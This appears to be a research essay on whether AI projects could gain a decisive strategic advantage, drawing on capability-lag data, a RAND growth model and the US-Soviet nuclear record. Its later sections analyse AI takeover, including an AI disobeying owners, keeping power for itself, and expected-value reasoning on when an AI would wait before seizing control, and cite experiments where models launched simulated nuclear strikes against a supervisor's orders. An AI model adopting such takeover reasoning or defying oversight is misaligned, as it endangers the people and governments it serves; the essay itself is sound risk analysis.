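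Kokotajlo's decisive lead of 400 points applied to war, while these scores measure how well models please readers. Stanford HAI also warns that a company can tune its models to the leaderboard. Two models could be almost tied on the leaderboard and still differ greatly at designing weapons or running a long cyberattack.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines dozens of tests into a single index. In spring 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159.4 on it, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 156.6 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156.2. The leading models have gained about 15 points a year since 2024, so the three companies were within about two and a half months of each other. The uncertainty in their scores was larger than the gaps between them. Positions change with every release. Between 2024 and early 2026, OpenAI ranged from 1.6 months ahead of the trend to 5.7 months behind it,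 and Anthropic from 1.2 to 7.1 months behind.

The gap between countries is wider. Every model at the front of the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen. Ahmed (2026) reported in November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind their competitors, which would still be within the range of the past three years.

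Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, show how soon a capability might reach people outside the leading companies. The best of them trailed the best closed models by about three months in October 2025. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months. The gap in hacking ability appears to be longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months in October 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

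The institute, known as AISI, describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with the best closed models can act before others get similar capabilities without the safeguards. The defenders are trying to close the leader's window before anyone else's opens. They may need longer than a few months. Attackers can use a published fix to find the flaw before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks at a cost of about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published those fixes but not yet sent them to users.

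All these lags are rough estimates. Companies release models every few weeks or months, so an analyst has to match a trailing model to a slightly better or slightly worse one, or fit smooth curves to the leading and trailing models. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 prefers to fit curves. A bigger problem is that the leading companies keep some of their best models private. Edwards and Emberson say their four-month estimate is probably too low for this reason. A project close to a DSA would have a strong reason to keep its best model private, so public scores are least reliable for the projects that matter most here.

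In November 2026, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which drew on internal company data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research.

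By Kokotajlo's correction, if every company doubled its pace, a six-month lead would shrink to three months. If only one company did, its lead would grow. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so it doesn't show which of these is happening. Anthropic did, however, hoard information by removing from the public version of the assessment most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up.

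### A model of small head starts

Even if lags are only a few months, a leader might turn a small head start into a permanent one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, models how this could happen between a leading economy and a follower. It defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter.

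The model tracks the leader's advantage in AI quality, AI use and the hardware to run AI. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use yields experience that improves the AI, and the extra income pays for more hardware. The follower economy can narrow the gap by copying technology and catching up in adopting it. When hardware is plentiful, the gap widens if *ab* is greater than *cd*, where *a* is how strongly use improves quality, *b* is how strongly quality increases use, and *c* and *d* are the yearly rates at which the gaps in quality and use would close on their own.

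In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *b* are both 0.9 and the closing rates, *c* and *d*, are both 0.2. Then *ab* is 0.81 and *cd* is 0.04, so the gap grows even though each advantage would fade on its own. In another example, *a* is 0.05, *b* is 0.1, and *c* and *d* are both 0.25. Then *ab* is 0.005 and *cd* is 0.0625, so the economies converge. The gap can also widen without this loop if better AI directly speeds up the leader's AI research by more than copying erodes its lead. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

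Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with values drawn at random from wide ranges, and gave the leader a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table shows how often the leader's income per person reached a hundred times the follower's within twenty years, depending on how quickly investment responded to higher productivity.

| Head start | Fast investment | Slow investment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 45.8% | 38.8% |
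| 6 months | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 62.0% | 58.4% |

About a fifth of the runs converged, whatever the length of the head start. In the rest, a longer head start led to a larger eventual gap. In this model, then, a three-month lead could be as permanent as a two-year lead.

These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. An intelligence explosion was present in 96% of the runs that reached the hundredfold gap, and Sytsma chose a range for the relevant value that allowed an explosion in five-eighths of all draws. That range had no historical precedent, and its upper end rests on the assumption that the leader would keep a quarter of any speed-up in software research instead of all of it spreading. With a narrower range, the hundredfold gap would be much rarer. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers completely,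 that companies can deploy it reliably and that nobody loses control of it. A three-month head start in the model is a period in which the leader's advantages grow for outside reasons, and because they can grow quickly or hardly at all, it is not quite the same as a three-month lag.

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. A moderately strong attempt to restrict the leader's chips, research and infrastructure prevented the hundredfold gap in 68% of the runs without an intelligence explosion, but in only 6% of those with one.

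The model gives Christiano's objection some support, because the leader pulls ahead partly by using its AI widely and reinvesting the income, which a secretive project could not do as easily. But the model does not show that an early lead would be decisive in a war, because even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear. A follower three months behind could develop a dangerous weapon long before then, and might have more reason to use the weapon if it saw that it was becoming permanently poorer.

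### Two discoveries at OpenAI and Anthropic

Two results from late 2026 show how close the leading companies can be. One concerned 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of simple logical conditions can all be true at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the time needed to solve the hardest cases grows exponentially with their size. On 26 October, OpenAI released a refutation that its AI had found. Anthropic published one too. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input.

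Anthropic's system had the central idea ten days before OpenAI released its result, though OpenAI's system may have found its own even earlier. The two companies independently and almost simultaneously reached a result that everyone else had failed to find. They lost their lead almost as soon as the proof was public. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow noted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* that researchers had posted simpler proofs within days.

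The other result was closer to a weapon. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, they said they had told the American government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the affected algorithms. They chose the date together, so it does not show how far apart the discoveries were, but the announcement shows that neither company had the capability to itself for long enough to make it useless to the other.

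For a time, then, two rivals had knowledge that an attacker would want and that most defenders lacked. Defenders can protect themselves by switching to newer encryption standards, which the weaknesses do not affect. Both companies plan to finish their own switch in the first half of 2027, and they said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Breaking some encryption is far less than a project would need to defeat governments and rule in their place, and solving 3-SAT faster is even less. The two episodes are evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic are close in capability, but they don't show that either has a DSA.

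## What the US-Soviet nuclear record shows

No AI project has had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), so ryan_b's example of the United States and the Soviet Union is the nearest thing to a test case. It only weakly supports the idea that two rivals can have a DSA at once. The United States may have had a first-strike advantage from about 1952 to the early 1960s, but did not use it. The Soviet Union probably never had one, although many Americans expected it to gain one in the 1950s. By the time both countries had arsenals that fitted ryan_b's phrase "extinction-grade", neither could attack the other without ruining itself.

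### The American monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The United States had the only atomic bombs, and very few of them, from July 1945 until 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first. The American figures below come from the U.S. Department of Energy. The number of warheads in 1965 is from its *Transparency in the U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (2024), and the rest are from its *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*. The Soviet estimates are from *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a list on the website of CNDP, an Indian disarmament coalition. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

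| Year | American warheads | American megatons | Soviet warheads (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 72.8 | 120 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 2,880 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 20,491 | 1,605 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 15,153 | 6,129 |

Other counts of the early arsenal are higher. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 110 warheads for 1948 and 235 for 1949. Hardly anyone knew the number at the time. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the law that put the bomb under civilian control, asked in a 1949 speech whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs" (quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy*, 2010).

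The bombs were also hard to deliver. In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey reports that from 1946 to mid-1948 only 30 to 35 American aircraft could carry them, and these could reach Soviet targets only from bases abroad. A crew of thirty-nine needed nearly two days to assemble one bomb. In mid-1948 all the assembly teams together could prepare two a day, so 50 bombs would have taken 25 days. General Curtis LeMay took command of Strategic Air Command, the long-range bomber force, late that year and ordered a practice attack. No crew hit the target, and half of the 303 simulated bombs would have landed more than three kilometres away, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy it.

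American planners also lacked good maps and photographs of the Soviet Union. Farquhar titled the chapter on 1945 and 1946 in *Need to Know*, his history of aerial reconnaissance, "Groping in the Dark". A war plan of late 1949 raised the number of target areas to 123, but the air force had enough information to attack only 60 of them.

In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, on a plan to attack 70 Soviet urban areas with atomic bombs in about thirty days. The report, *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949), estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, though not permanently. It would not make the Soviet Union surrender or seriously weaken its leaders' control, and most of the population would become more willing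 to fight. Soviet armies would eventually run short of fuel, but they could still advance quickly into Western Europe and the Middle East. These estimates assumed that every bomb reached its target, because the committee had orders to leave the chances of delivery to another study.

The Soviet army was the main reason the bomb could not settle a war by itself. Avey puts it at 175 divisions, which could grow to 320 within thirty days of mobilisation. In March 1949 the British estimated that the West had about ten divisions to resist an attack. American officials thought Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe in about six months, and some thought it would take only two.

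American plans for war with the Soviet Union began with a retreat. Holloway's *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* describes one in which the Western allies would lose most of Europe, hold Britain and North Africa, bomb the Soviet Union and then fight their way back as they had in 1944. The limited Soviet evidence suggests that planners in Moscow expected much the same war. Holloway concludes that in the first five years after 1945, neither side's military planners thought the bomb would win a world war by itself.

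Historians seldom use Bostrom's term, but these findings are strong evidence that the United States did not have a DSA during its nuclear monopoly. Any such advantage would have had to be unconditional, because the Soviet Union had no nuclear weapons for a surprise attack to destroy, so the United States stood to gain much less from moving first than it did later.

The United States arguably did have a DSA, or something close to it. Its economy was almost three times the size of the Soviet Union's in 1949, and its planners expected to mobilise and invade after the bombing. If a takeover may take several years, a country that could win a long war might qualify. Avey also argues that the monopoly made Soviet leaders cautious. They blockaded West Berlin in 1948, but made few preparations for a wider war and accepted defeat when the Americans supplied the city by air. Avey concedes that there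 is little direct evidence that the bomb influenced their decisions in that crisis.

Whether the United States had a DSA also depends on the threshold used. Pimpale considers the period from the late 1940s to the mid-1950s a close analogue to being first with superintelligence, and counts an actor as having a DSA if it can, and plausibly would, stop all others from developing stronger technology while continuing to develop its own. By that definition, the United States in 1947 needed only to prevent the Soviet Union from building a bomb, not to conquer it. In *Nuclear Monopoly*, which Blackwell reviewed in *A-Bomb Monopoly and Centenary*, George Quester asks why the Americans did not preserve their monopoly by threats or war. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy, and expected it to give in.

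The Soviet Union probably would not have given in to an American threat of war. Stalin ordered a crash programme to build the bomb two weeks after Hiroshima, and Holloway writes that he was deliberately stubborn under American pressure because he was afraid of seeming weak. If he had refused, the Americans would have had to start the war described by the Harmon committee, and they would probably have lost most of Europe early on. Even if they had won, they might have had to fight further wars to preserve the victory. *Historical Trends on Preemption* attributes the peace of the Roman Empire to constant attacks on supposed threats until none remained.

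### The debate over preventive war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become too strong later, and makes a pre-emptive attack because it thinks the rival is about to strike. American officers often didn't clearly distinguish the two in the late 1940s, while arguing about what to do before the Soviet Union had a bomb.

Gentile (2000), in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, found that the idea of preventive war was widespread in the US armed forces, though leaders were often cryptic about it. In 1947 the board that evaluated the atomic tests at Bikini argued that "offensive measures will be the only generally effective means of defense". The board wanted the United States to redefine aggression so that it could attack before an enemy did. The Joint Chiefs bracketed these passages when they sent the report to President Truman, and told him that such a large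 change was a political decision.

Some of the boldest public calls for preventive war came after the US nuclear monopoly had ended. In August 1950, a year after the Soviet test, Francis Matthews, the secretary of the navy, said in a speech that the United States should be willing to pay even "the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, recommended preventive war in an interview soon after and lost his post. Truman rejected the idea and later wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

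The historian Marc Trachtenberg argued in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) that worries about a closing window had influenced American policy much more than scholars had recognised. The asset was nuclear superiority, which officials expected to lose value as the Soviet arsenal grew. The article covers 1949 to 1954, mostly after the American nuclear monopoly had ended. His later essay *Making Grand Strategy* (1999), which draws on the article, emphasises that NSC-68, a secret policy paper of April 1950, went beyond containing the Soviet Union. Its drafters wanted enough military superiority to force Soviet power back without fighting.

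The Americans did not have that superiority in 1950. Trachtenberg says that the rearmament they began late that year took two years to transform the military balance, by which time Truman was about to leave office. The United States had the bomb four years before the Soviet Union, but this did not give it four years of usable advantage, because it still had to produce bombs and aircraft in quantity and build bases. By the time it had done so, the Soviet Union had bombs too, though far fewer.

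When President Eisenhower took office in 1953, the US had a larger nuclear arsenal than the Soviet Union. That year he asked his secretary of state whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the best available moment. He decided against it, and by the end of 1954 official policy ruled out preventive war. Pimpale quotes Eisenhower's objection to the number of dead: "There just aren't enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets." In 1954 Eisenhower also asked senior officers what they would do after a victory that left no government between the Elbe and Vladivostok.

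Historians still disagree about how close the United States came to preventive war. In a discussion of Trachtenberg's later work (Jervis, Betts and colleagues, 2012, *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*), Richard Betts praises him for admitting that his research changed his mind about how common the motive for preventive war was. Betts also thinks that he understates the difference between preventive and pre-emptive attacks and is somewhat too sympathetic to the argument for preventive war. *Rethinking the Bomb* (2019) argues that neither the leading theories nor the leading histories fully explain American leaders' decisions about the bomb. It would therefore be rash to attribute their restraint to any single cause, including the uncertainty that ryan_b proposed.

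### Bombers that a surprise attack could destroy

In the 1950s American analysts began to worry that the Soviet Union could disarm the United States. Albert Wohlstetter and three colleagues at RAND studied where the air force should base its bombers. The main American bomber, the B-47, could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back without refuelling, so the air force planned to move its B-47s to overseas bases if war broke out and attack from there.

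Overseas bases within easy reach of Soviet targets were also within reach of Soviet bombers. The RAND team calculated that a surprise attack with 120 atomic bombs could destroy 75 to 85% of the B-47s while they were on those bases. The Soviet Union had 120 warheads in 1953, according to CNDP's list. In 1954 the team recommended keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only for brief refuelling stops, which would also cost less. The air force adopted much of this advice. By 1956 the team was warning that bases in the United States were becoming vulnerable too, and it recommended shelters and faster take-offs.

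In *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, Wohlstetter listed six requirements for retaliation. A country has to keep its force running safely in peacetime, ensure that it survives the attack, and decide to use it and get the order to the crews. The bombers must then reach the enemy without running out of fuel, get past its air defences and destroy targets that it may have sheltered or dispersed. If a force had an 80% chance of meeting each requirement, and the chances were independent, it would succeed only about 26% of the time.

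If the United States and the Soviet Union had both depended on exposed bombers, each might have had a first-strike advantage over the other at the same time. The evidence suggests that only one of them depended on such bombers.

The Soviet Union lacked the forces to disarm the United States. Around 1950 its bombers could reach most of the country only on one-way missions. In 1956 it had about 30 of its new M-4 long-range bombers, which had trouble reaching the continental United States and returning. American intelligence then predicted that the Soviets would have hundreds of intercontinental missiles by about 1960. In 1961 analysts revised their estimate of the number in service to four, all at a single site. The United States had about forty at the time. Four missiles could have killed millions of people but could not have destroyed an air force spread over dozens of bases.

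The United States was much closer to being able to disarm the Soviet Union. Soviet long-range bombers used only a few airfields and usually had no nuclear weapons on board, and the first missiles took many hours to prepare for launch. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, the White House adviser Carl Kaysen worked on a plan for a small surprise attack on these forces. He thought it had a fair chance of succeeding, but could not rule out that surviving Soviet weapons would kill millions of Americans. Soviet medium-range missiles and bombers could also have devastated Western Europe.

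A few surviving weapons mattered much more after 1952, when the United States tested a hydrogen bomb. The average American warhead had a yield of about 25 kilotons in 1949 and 1.2 megatons in 1955, nearly fifty times as much. Holloway quotes a 1954 letter from Winston Churchill to Eisenhower, in which Churchill said he had been told that four or five of the latest bombs would obliterate several million people in London. If an attack destroyed 95 of 100 such weapons, the remaining five would be enough to do that.

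Holloway thinks that by the mid-1950s the leaders of the nuclear states all considered nuclear war unacceptable and knew that the others did too. Nikita Khrushchev came home from the 1955 Geneva summit encouraged that his enemies "probably feared us as much as we feared them". CNDP estimates that the Soviet Union had 200 warheads that year, against an official American total of 2,422. Eisenhower and Khrushchev could therefore deter each other with very unequal arsenals, because each could find war unacceptable without believing that he would lose everything.

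Each side's beliefs about the nuclear balance matter as much to the 2019 argument as the balance itself. From about 1957 to 1961, many American officials believed that both countries had, or would soon have, a first-strike advantage, but probably only the United States had anything like one. If those officials had acted on their belief, they could have started a war over a Soviet capability that did not exist.

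### Submarines and hardened missiles

Both countries later acquired forces that a surprise attack could not reliably destroy. In November 1960 the submarine *George Washington* began the first American patrol with Polaris missiles. It carried sixteen, and an attacker would have had to find the submarine before it could fire them. By 1967 the United States had 41 such submarines and 1,054 intercontinental missiles in underground silos that only a very close explosion could destroy. The Soviet Union built its own silos in the 1960s and began regular patrols with comparable submarines late in the decade.

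A large missile arsenal makes a perfect first strike against it extremely hard. The table shows an attacker's chance of destroying every missile, assuming the same independent chance of destroying each one.

| Missiles to destroy | 95% chance for each | 99% chance for each | 99.9% chance for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 81% | 96% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 90% |
| 1,000 | almost zero | 0.004% | 37% |

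An attack with a 95% chance of destroying each missile would have had a good chance of destroying all four Soviet missiles of 1961. Against 1,000 missiles, it would leave about 50 on average. Real failures would not be independent. One mistake, such as a wrong estimate of how strong the silos were, could make the whole attack fail, while a common weakness in the defender's communications could disable many missiles at once.

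The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967, according to the U.S. Department of Energy. That total includes battlefield weapons and inactive warheads, so it is a poor measure of how many could survive an attack and retaliate. In the 1960s Robert McNamara, the secretary of defence, set the standard that the surviving forces should be able to kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. He thought this would take about 400 one-megaton warheads. More warheads would add little, because the biggest cities and factories would already be gone.

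By around 1970, both the US and the Soviet Union had a second-strike capability by this kind of standard, so their arsenals gave neither side a decisive strategic advantage. ryan_b had used those arsenals as an example of two sides holding such an advantage at once.

### Doubts about the surviving forces

Neither government treated this balance as permanent. The conclusion of *In Search of Superiority* (Njolstad 1994), a history of American nuclear policy from Truman to Bush, is titled "A continuous search for superiority". In the 1970s both countries put several warheads on each missile, so one missile could threaten several silos. Paul Nitze, the main drafter of NSC-68, warned that Soviet missiles could soon destroy most American land-based missiles. But those missiles could not have destroyed American submarines at sea, so the Soviet Union would not have had a decisive strategic advantage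 even if Nitze was right.

Brendan Green and Austin Long argue that Soviet nuclear forces were less secure than American ones. In *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* (2015), they describe how American intelligence learned to track Soviet submarines with underwater microphones and attack submarines, and made progress against mobile missiles on land. *The MAD Who Wasn't There* (2017), also by Green and Long, argues that Soviet leaders of the late Cold War knew about these weaknesses and doubted that they could count on retaliating. MAD stands for mutual assured destruction, the theory that neither side could escape ruin in a nuclear war.

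Keir Lieber and Daryl Press made a similar argument about the years after the Cold War. In *The End of MAD?* (2006), they modelled an American surprise attack on Russia, whose arsenal had shrunk and whose submarines seldom went on patrol. They found that the attack would have a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. They later argued that better accuracy and sensors had made nuclear forces in general easier to destroy. Critics replied that the model relied on complete surprise and on many systems working as planned, and that Russia could send more submarines to sea in a crisis.

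These arguments weaken the claim that large arsenals always rule out a DSA. They give much less support to the claim that two rivals can have one at the same time, because they concern an American ability to disarm the Soviet Union or Russia. None of the four scholars argues that Moscow could also have disarmed the United States. The ability to track most of an enemy's submarines also falls short of a DSA, since a single submarine that escaped could destroy many cities. There is a strong argument that the United States had a greater ability to disarm its rival than it publicly claimed, but only a weak one that any president could have counted on it.

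### Which period fits, and how AI differs

The 1950s fit ryan_b's comment best, though they support one of its two suggestions better than the other. The United States may have had a decisive advantage and let the window for using it close, as ryan_b expects AI systems to do. The two countries did not both hold such an advantage at once, though American analysts feared they did. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, compares the AI races between companies and between the United States and China with the nuclear race of the late 1950s and early 1960s. The comparison helps show how fear of a rival can grow faster than the rival's forces, but AI differs from the bomb in ways that could make two simultaneous holders more likely.

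AI differs from nuclear weapons in the time between invention and mass production. The United States needed three years to go from 2 bombs to 50. A company can run as many copies of an AI model as its computers allow on the day it finishes training the model. A window might therefore open almost as soon as a project develops a dangerous capability. This is less likely if the takeover needs drones, laboratories or factories, which take time to build however many copies of the model are running.

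The ease of copying an AI model also helps rivals. Even with stolen designs, the Soviet Union had to make its own plutonium, and Holloway reports that it did not have enough for a second bomb until November 1949 or a third until December. Someone who stole the files of a trained AI model would have a working system and need only computers to run it. The theft could shorten a lead from a year to days and give two projects the same capability at almost the same time.

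AI capabilities are also harder to assess than missiles. Americans badly misjudged the Soviet missile force, even though missiles are large and sit on fixed sites, and corrected the error once satellites had photographed the country. A satellite can photograph a data centre, but the picture will not show whether a model inside can design a pathogen or break into a military network. The model's developers may not know until they test it. Forecasting is also difficult. According to Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the Soviet test of 1949 surprised even people who had predicted the date roughly right.

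Deterring a rival is also harder with a weapon that works only in secret. Pimpale distinguishes public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, from covert ones, which opponents could neutralise if they knew about them. A state can show that it has missiles and still use them later, but a project that revealed a flaw in its rival's software would give the rival a chance to repair it. Two projects could therefore each have a first-strike advantage without knowing about the other's, which was hardly possible for two countries testing hydrogen bombs in the atmosphere.

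AI might also make a defeated rival easier to govern than the Soviet Union would have been for Eisenhower. The Harmon committee expected Soviet leaders to keep control of their people through an atomic attack, and the Americans had too few troops to replace those leaders quickly. A project with millions of capable AI systems might be able to run police forces, factories and ministries, although nobody has shown that it could do so against a hostile population.

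Finally, an AI system may have aims of its own. Truman kept the bombs out of military hands in peacetime, and the bombs could not act against that decision. An AI intended as a government's weapon might disobey orders or hold the strategic advantage itself. It might not care about the deaths that troubled Eisenhower, and it might have no cities for a rival to threaten. It might also refuse to attack when its owners wanted it to. American and Soviet leaders had families and countries to lose in a nuclear war, so their restraint is poor evidence of how a system with neither would behave.

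## How uncertainty can stop a holder from acting

ryan_b thought uncertainty would keep AI systems from using a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). A holder could doubt that its attack would work, that it had found everything its rival had hidden, that the rival would be unable to retaliate, that its own AI would obey, or that it could rebuild afterwards. A takeover may need all of these, so modest doubts about each can add up to serious doubt that it would succeed. Whether that doubt stops the holder depends on how bad failure would be and how well off the holder is without attacking.

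### What a holder may not know

A project cannot rehearse a takeover on the real target. It can test a cyberattack on a copy of its rival's network, but the copy may lack a recent update or a machine the project doesn't know about. Testing it on the real network might reveal the attack. In the interview *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence* (80000_Hours, 2026), Lalwani and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argue that an attacker could not test malware on a nuclear command network without risking an accidental nuclear war.

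Rivals also hide their weapons and AI systems. In 1949, American and British weather aircraft caught radioactive dust from the first Soviet bomb test on paper filters, yet some senior American officials still doubted that their monopoly had ended. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point predicts that there will be no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and argues that AI will help those who hide weapons as well as those who search for them. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use decoys that imitate the appearance, radar signature and heat of real equipment. An AI could add false images to a satellite feed, or steer underwater drones that behave like missile submarines. A rival's AI is also easy to hide, because the rival can keep copies on ordinary storage drives and restart it wherever there are enough computers.

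Some retaliation doesn't need a surviving government. British prime ministers write letters telling submarine commanders what to do if an attack has destroyed the state. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority downwards if the leadership can no longer communicate. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. An attacker can't find out beforehand whether these arrangements would work, and the defender may not know either.

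A government or company would also depend on its own AI to carry out the attack, and the AI, unlike a bomb, might disobey. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 on twelve models, some of which launched simulated nuclear strikes in defiance of a supervisor's commands. Owners who feared this would have a reason to hold back even if they were certain to defeat their rival, since the AI might keep what it won for itself. An AI holder may have the same doubt about the copies and successors it would rely on.

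Finally, the holder has to manage the world it has conquered. An AI might not know whether it could keep itself running without people. Running one automated factory wouldn't prove that it could, because human firms would still be supplying the factory's parts and power. For a human holder, the doubt is more likely to be political. Winter-Levy cites the American defeat in Vietnam as well as ryan_b's example of Afghanistan. North Korea resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economy is about a thousand times the size of its own.

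### How sure a holder has to be

A simple rule combines these doubts with the stakes. Let victory be worth 1 to the holder, failure *f* and waiting *w*, where waiting is better than failure and worse than victory. If an attack has a chance *p* of succeeding, it is worth *p* + (1 − *p*)*f* on average. Attacking is better than waiting when this is more than *w*, which means that

*p* > (*w* − *f*)/(1 − *f*).

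Suppose a holder thinks its weapon is 90% likely to work, its own AI is 90% likely to obey, and there is an 80% chance that it has found everything important its rival has hidden. If an attack needs all three and they are independent, it has a 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, chance of success. Suppose also that victory is worth 1, waiting 0.5 and failure −1. An attack with probability p of success is then worth 2p − 1, which is better than waiting only if p is above 75%. The holder therefore waits, even though each condition is likely to be met.

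Small changes in the estimates can reverse this decision. If the conditions tended to fail together, perhaps because all three estimates relied on the same bad piece of intelligence, the overall chance could be as high as 80%, and the holder would attack. It would also attack if it were somewhat overconfident and gave each condition a 95% chance, which would make the overall chance 86%. This restraint therefore depends on the holder judging its own plans realistically.

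The stakes matter as much as the odds. The table shows how likely success has to be for different values of waiting and failure.

| Value of waiting | Failure worth 0 | Failure worth −1 | Failure worth −9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 95% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 55% | 91% |

A holder that is comfortable as things are, and would lose everything by failing, needs to be nearly certain of success before it attacks. One with little to lose can rationally attack even when it will probably fail. If something makes waiting worse, such as the fear that a rival will attack, a lower chance of success is enough to justify attacking.

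Waiting can also be valuable because the holder may learn something. Suppose the 65% in the example reflects even odds that the plan is certain to work or has only a 30% chance, and a month of spying would reveal which. Attacking at once is worth 0.3 on average. Spying first is worth 0.75, because the holder would attack only if the plan was certain to work and would otherwise keep the 0.5 from waiting. This is a good reason to wait a month, but not to wait indefinitely. ryan_b's AI systems would let their windows close unused only if their doubts lasted longer than the windows.

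The 65% is also only the holder's estimate. If the true chance was 95%, the holder had a DSA and mistakenly did not use it. A project with no DSA could just as easily overestimate its chance and start a war.

Patell and Guest point out that America's adversaries may also be unsure whether AI could provide a DSA, whether the United States is on course to get one, and whether it would use one to destroy them. The less sure they are, the less the United States would have to do to persuade them not to attack first. The Modern War Institute article suggests that lasting uncertainty about the nuclear balance could weaken the incentive to strike first, but could also encourage arms racing and more aggressive spying. Successful spying would remove some of the uncertainty that had been restraining both sides.

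### Why an AI might be less cautious than people

Bostrom discussed uncertainty as one of several reasons why a human organisation might leave a DSA unused. Another is that people value extra resources less as they acquire more. Most people would not bet everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, and a state would not usually risk all its territory for a 10% chance of ten times as much. Both bets break even on average, but people refuse them because they value a second fortune less than the one they already have. A rich and secure state already has most of what it wants, so it values waiting nearly as much as victory.

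People also don't always choose the option with the best expected result. They may refuse to start a war no matter how well they expect it to go, or stop looking for improvements once things are good enough. Uncertainty adds to this caution. Even successful revolutions often fail to deliver what their leaders promised, and Bostrom thought this made people wary of acts that were irreversible, broke norms and had no precedent.

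Conspirators also have to worry about each other. In Bostrom's example, 60 members of a group of 100 could take power from the other 40. But then 35 of the 60 could turn on the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could turn on the last 15. Each member might end up among the losers, so each has a reason to respect the existing rules. Bostrom's final reason was that conquering the world with nuclear weapons would have taken an appalling toll in lives and money, even while only the United States had them.

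A superintelligent AI might lack all of these reasons. It might value the thousandth factory as much as the first, always choose the plan with the best expected result, judge more accurately whether a takeover would succeed, and have no fellow conspirators to fear. Better technology could also make conquest possible with little effort or harm. Bostrom imagined a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button without hurting anyone, and thought a first strike would then be much more tempting. In KatjaGrace's reading group, a participant called Larks suggested that the United States would have refused an even chance of world dominance or destruction, while an AI without risk aversion or moral rules might accept it to control all the space it could ever reach. That prize is so large that waiting and failing are both worth almost nothing by comparison, so the chance of success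 the AI would need before acting falls towards zero.

Such an AI would still have a reason to be patient. Suppose waiting a year would raise its chance of success from 65% to 95%, but with a 10% risk of losing the opportunity. Its overall chance would be 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, so it should wait. Although vast ambitions make the AI more willing to risk failure, they also make better odds more valuable to it. It would probably gamble only if its opportunity was about to disappear.

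Bostrom's point about seeing clearly also applies best to an AI with no equals. An AI far more capable than everyone else could probably work out what its opponents had hidden. Two AIs of similar ability could hide their forces equally well and try to mislead each other, so greater intelligence on both sides would not necessarily reduce either's uncertainty. ryan_b's suggestion is therefore more plausible for several near-equal holders than for a single superintelligence facing human governments.

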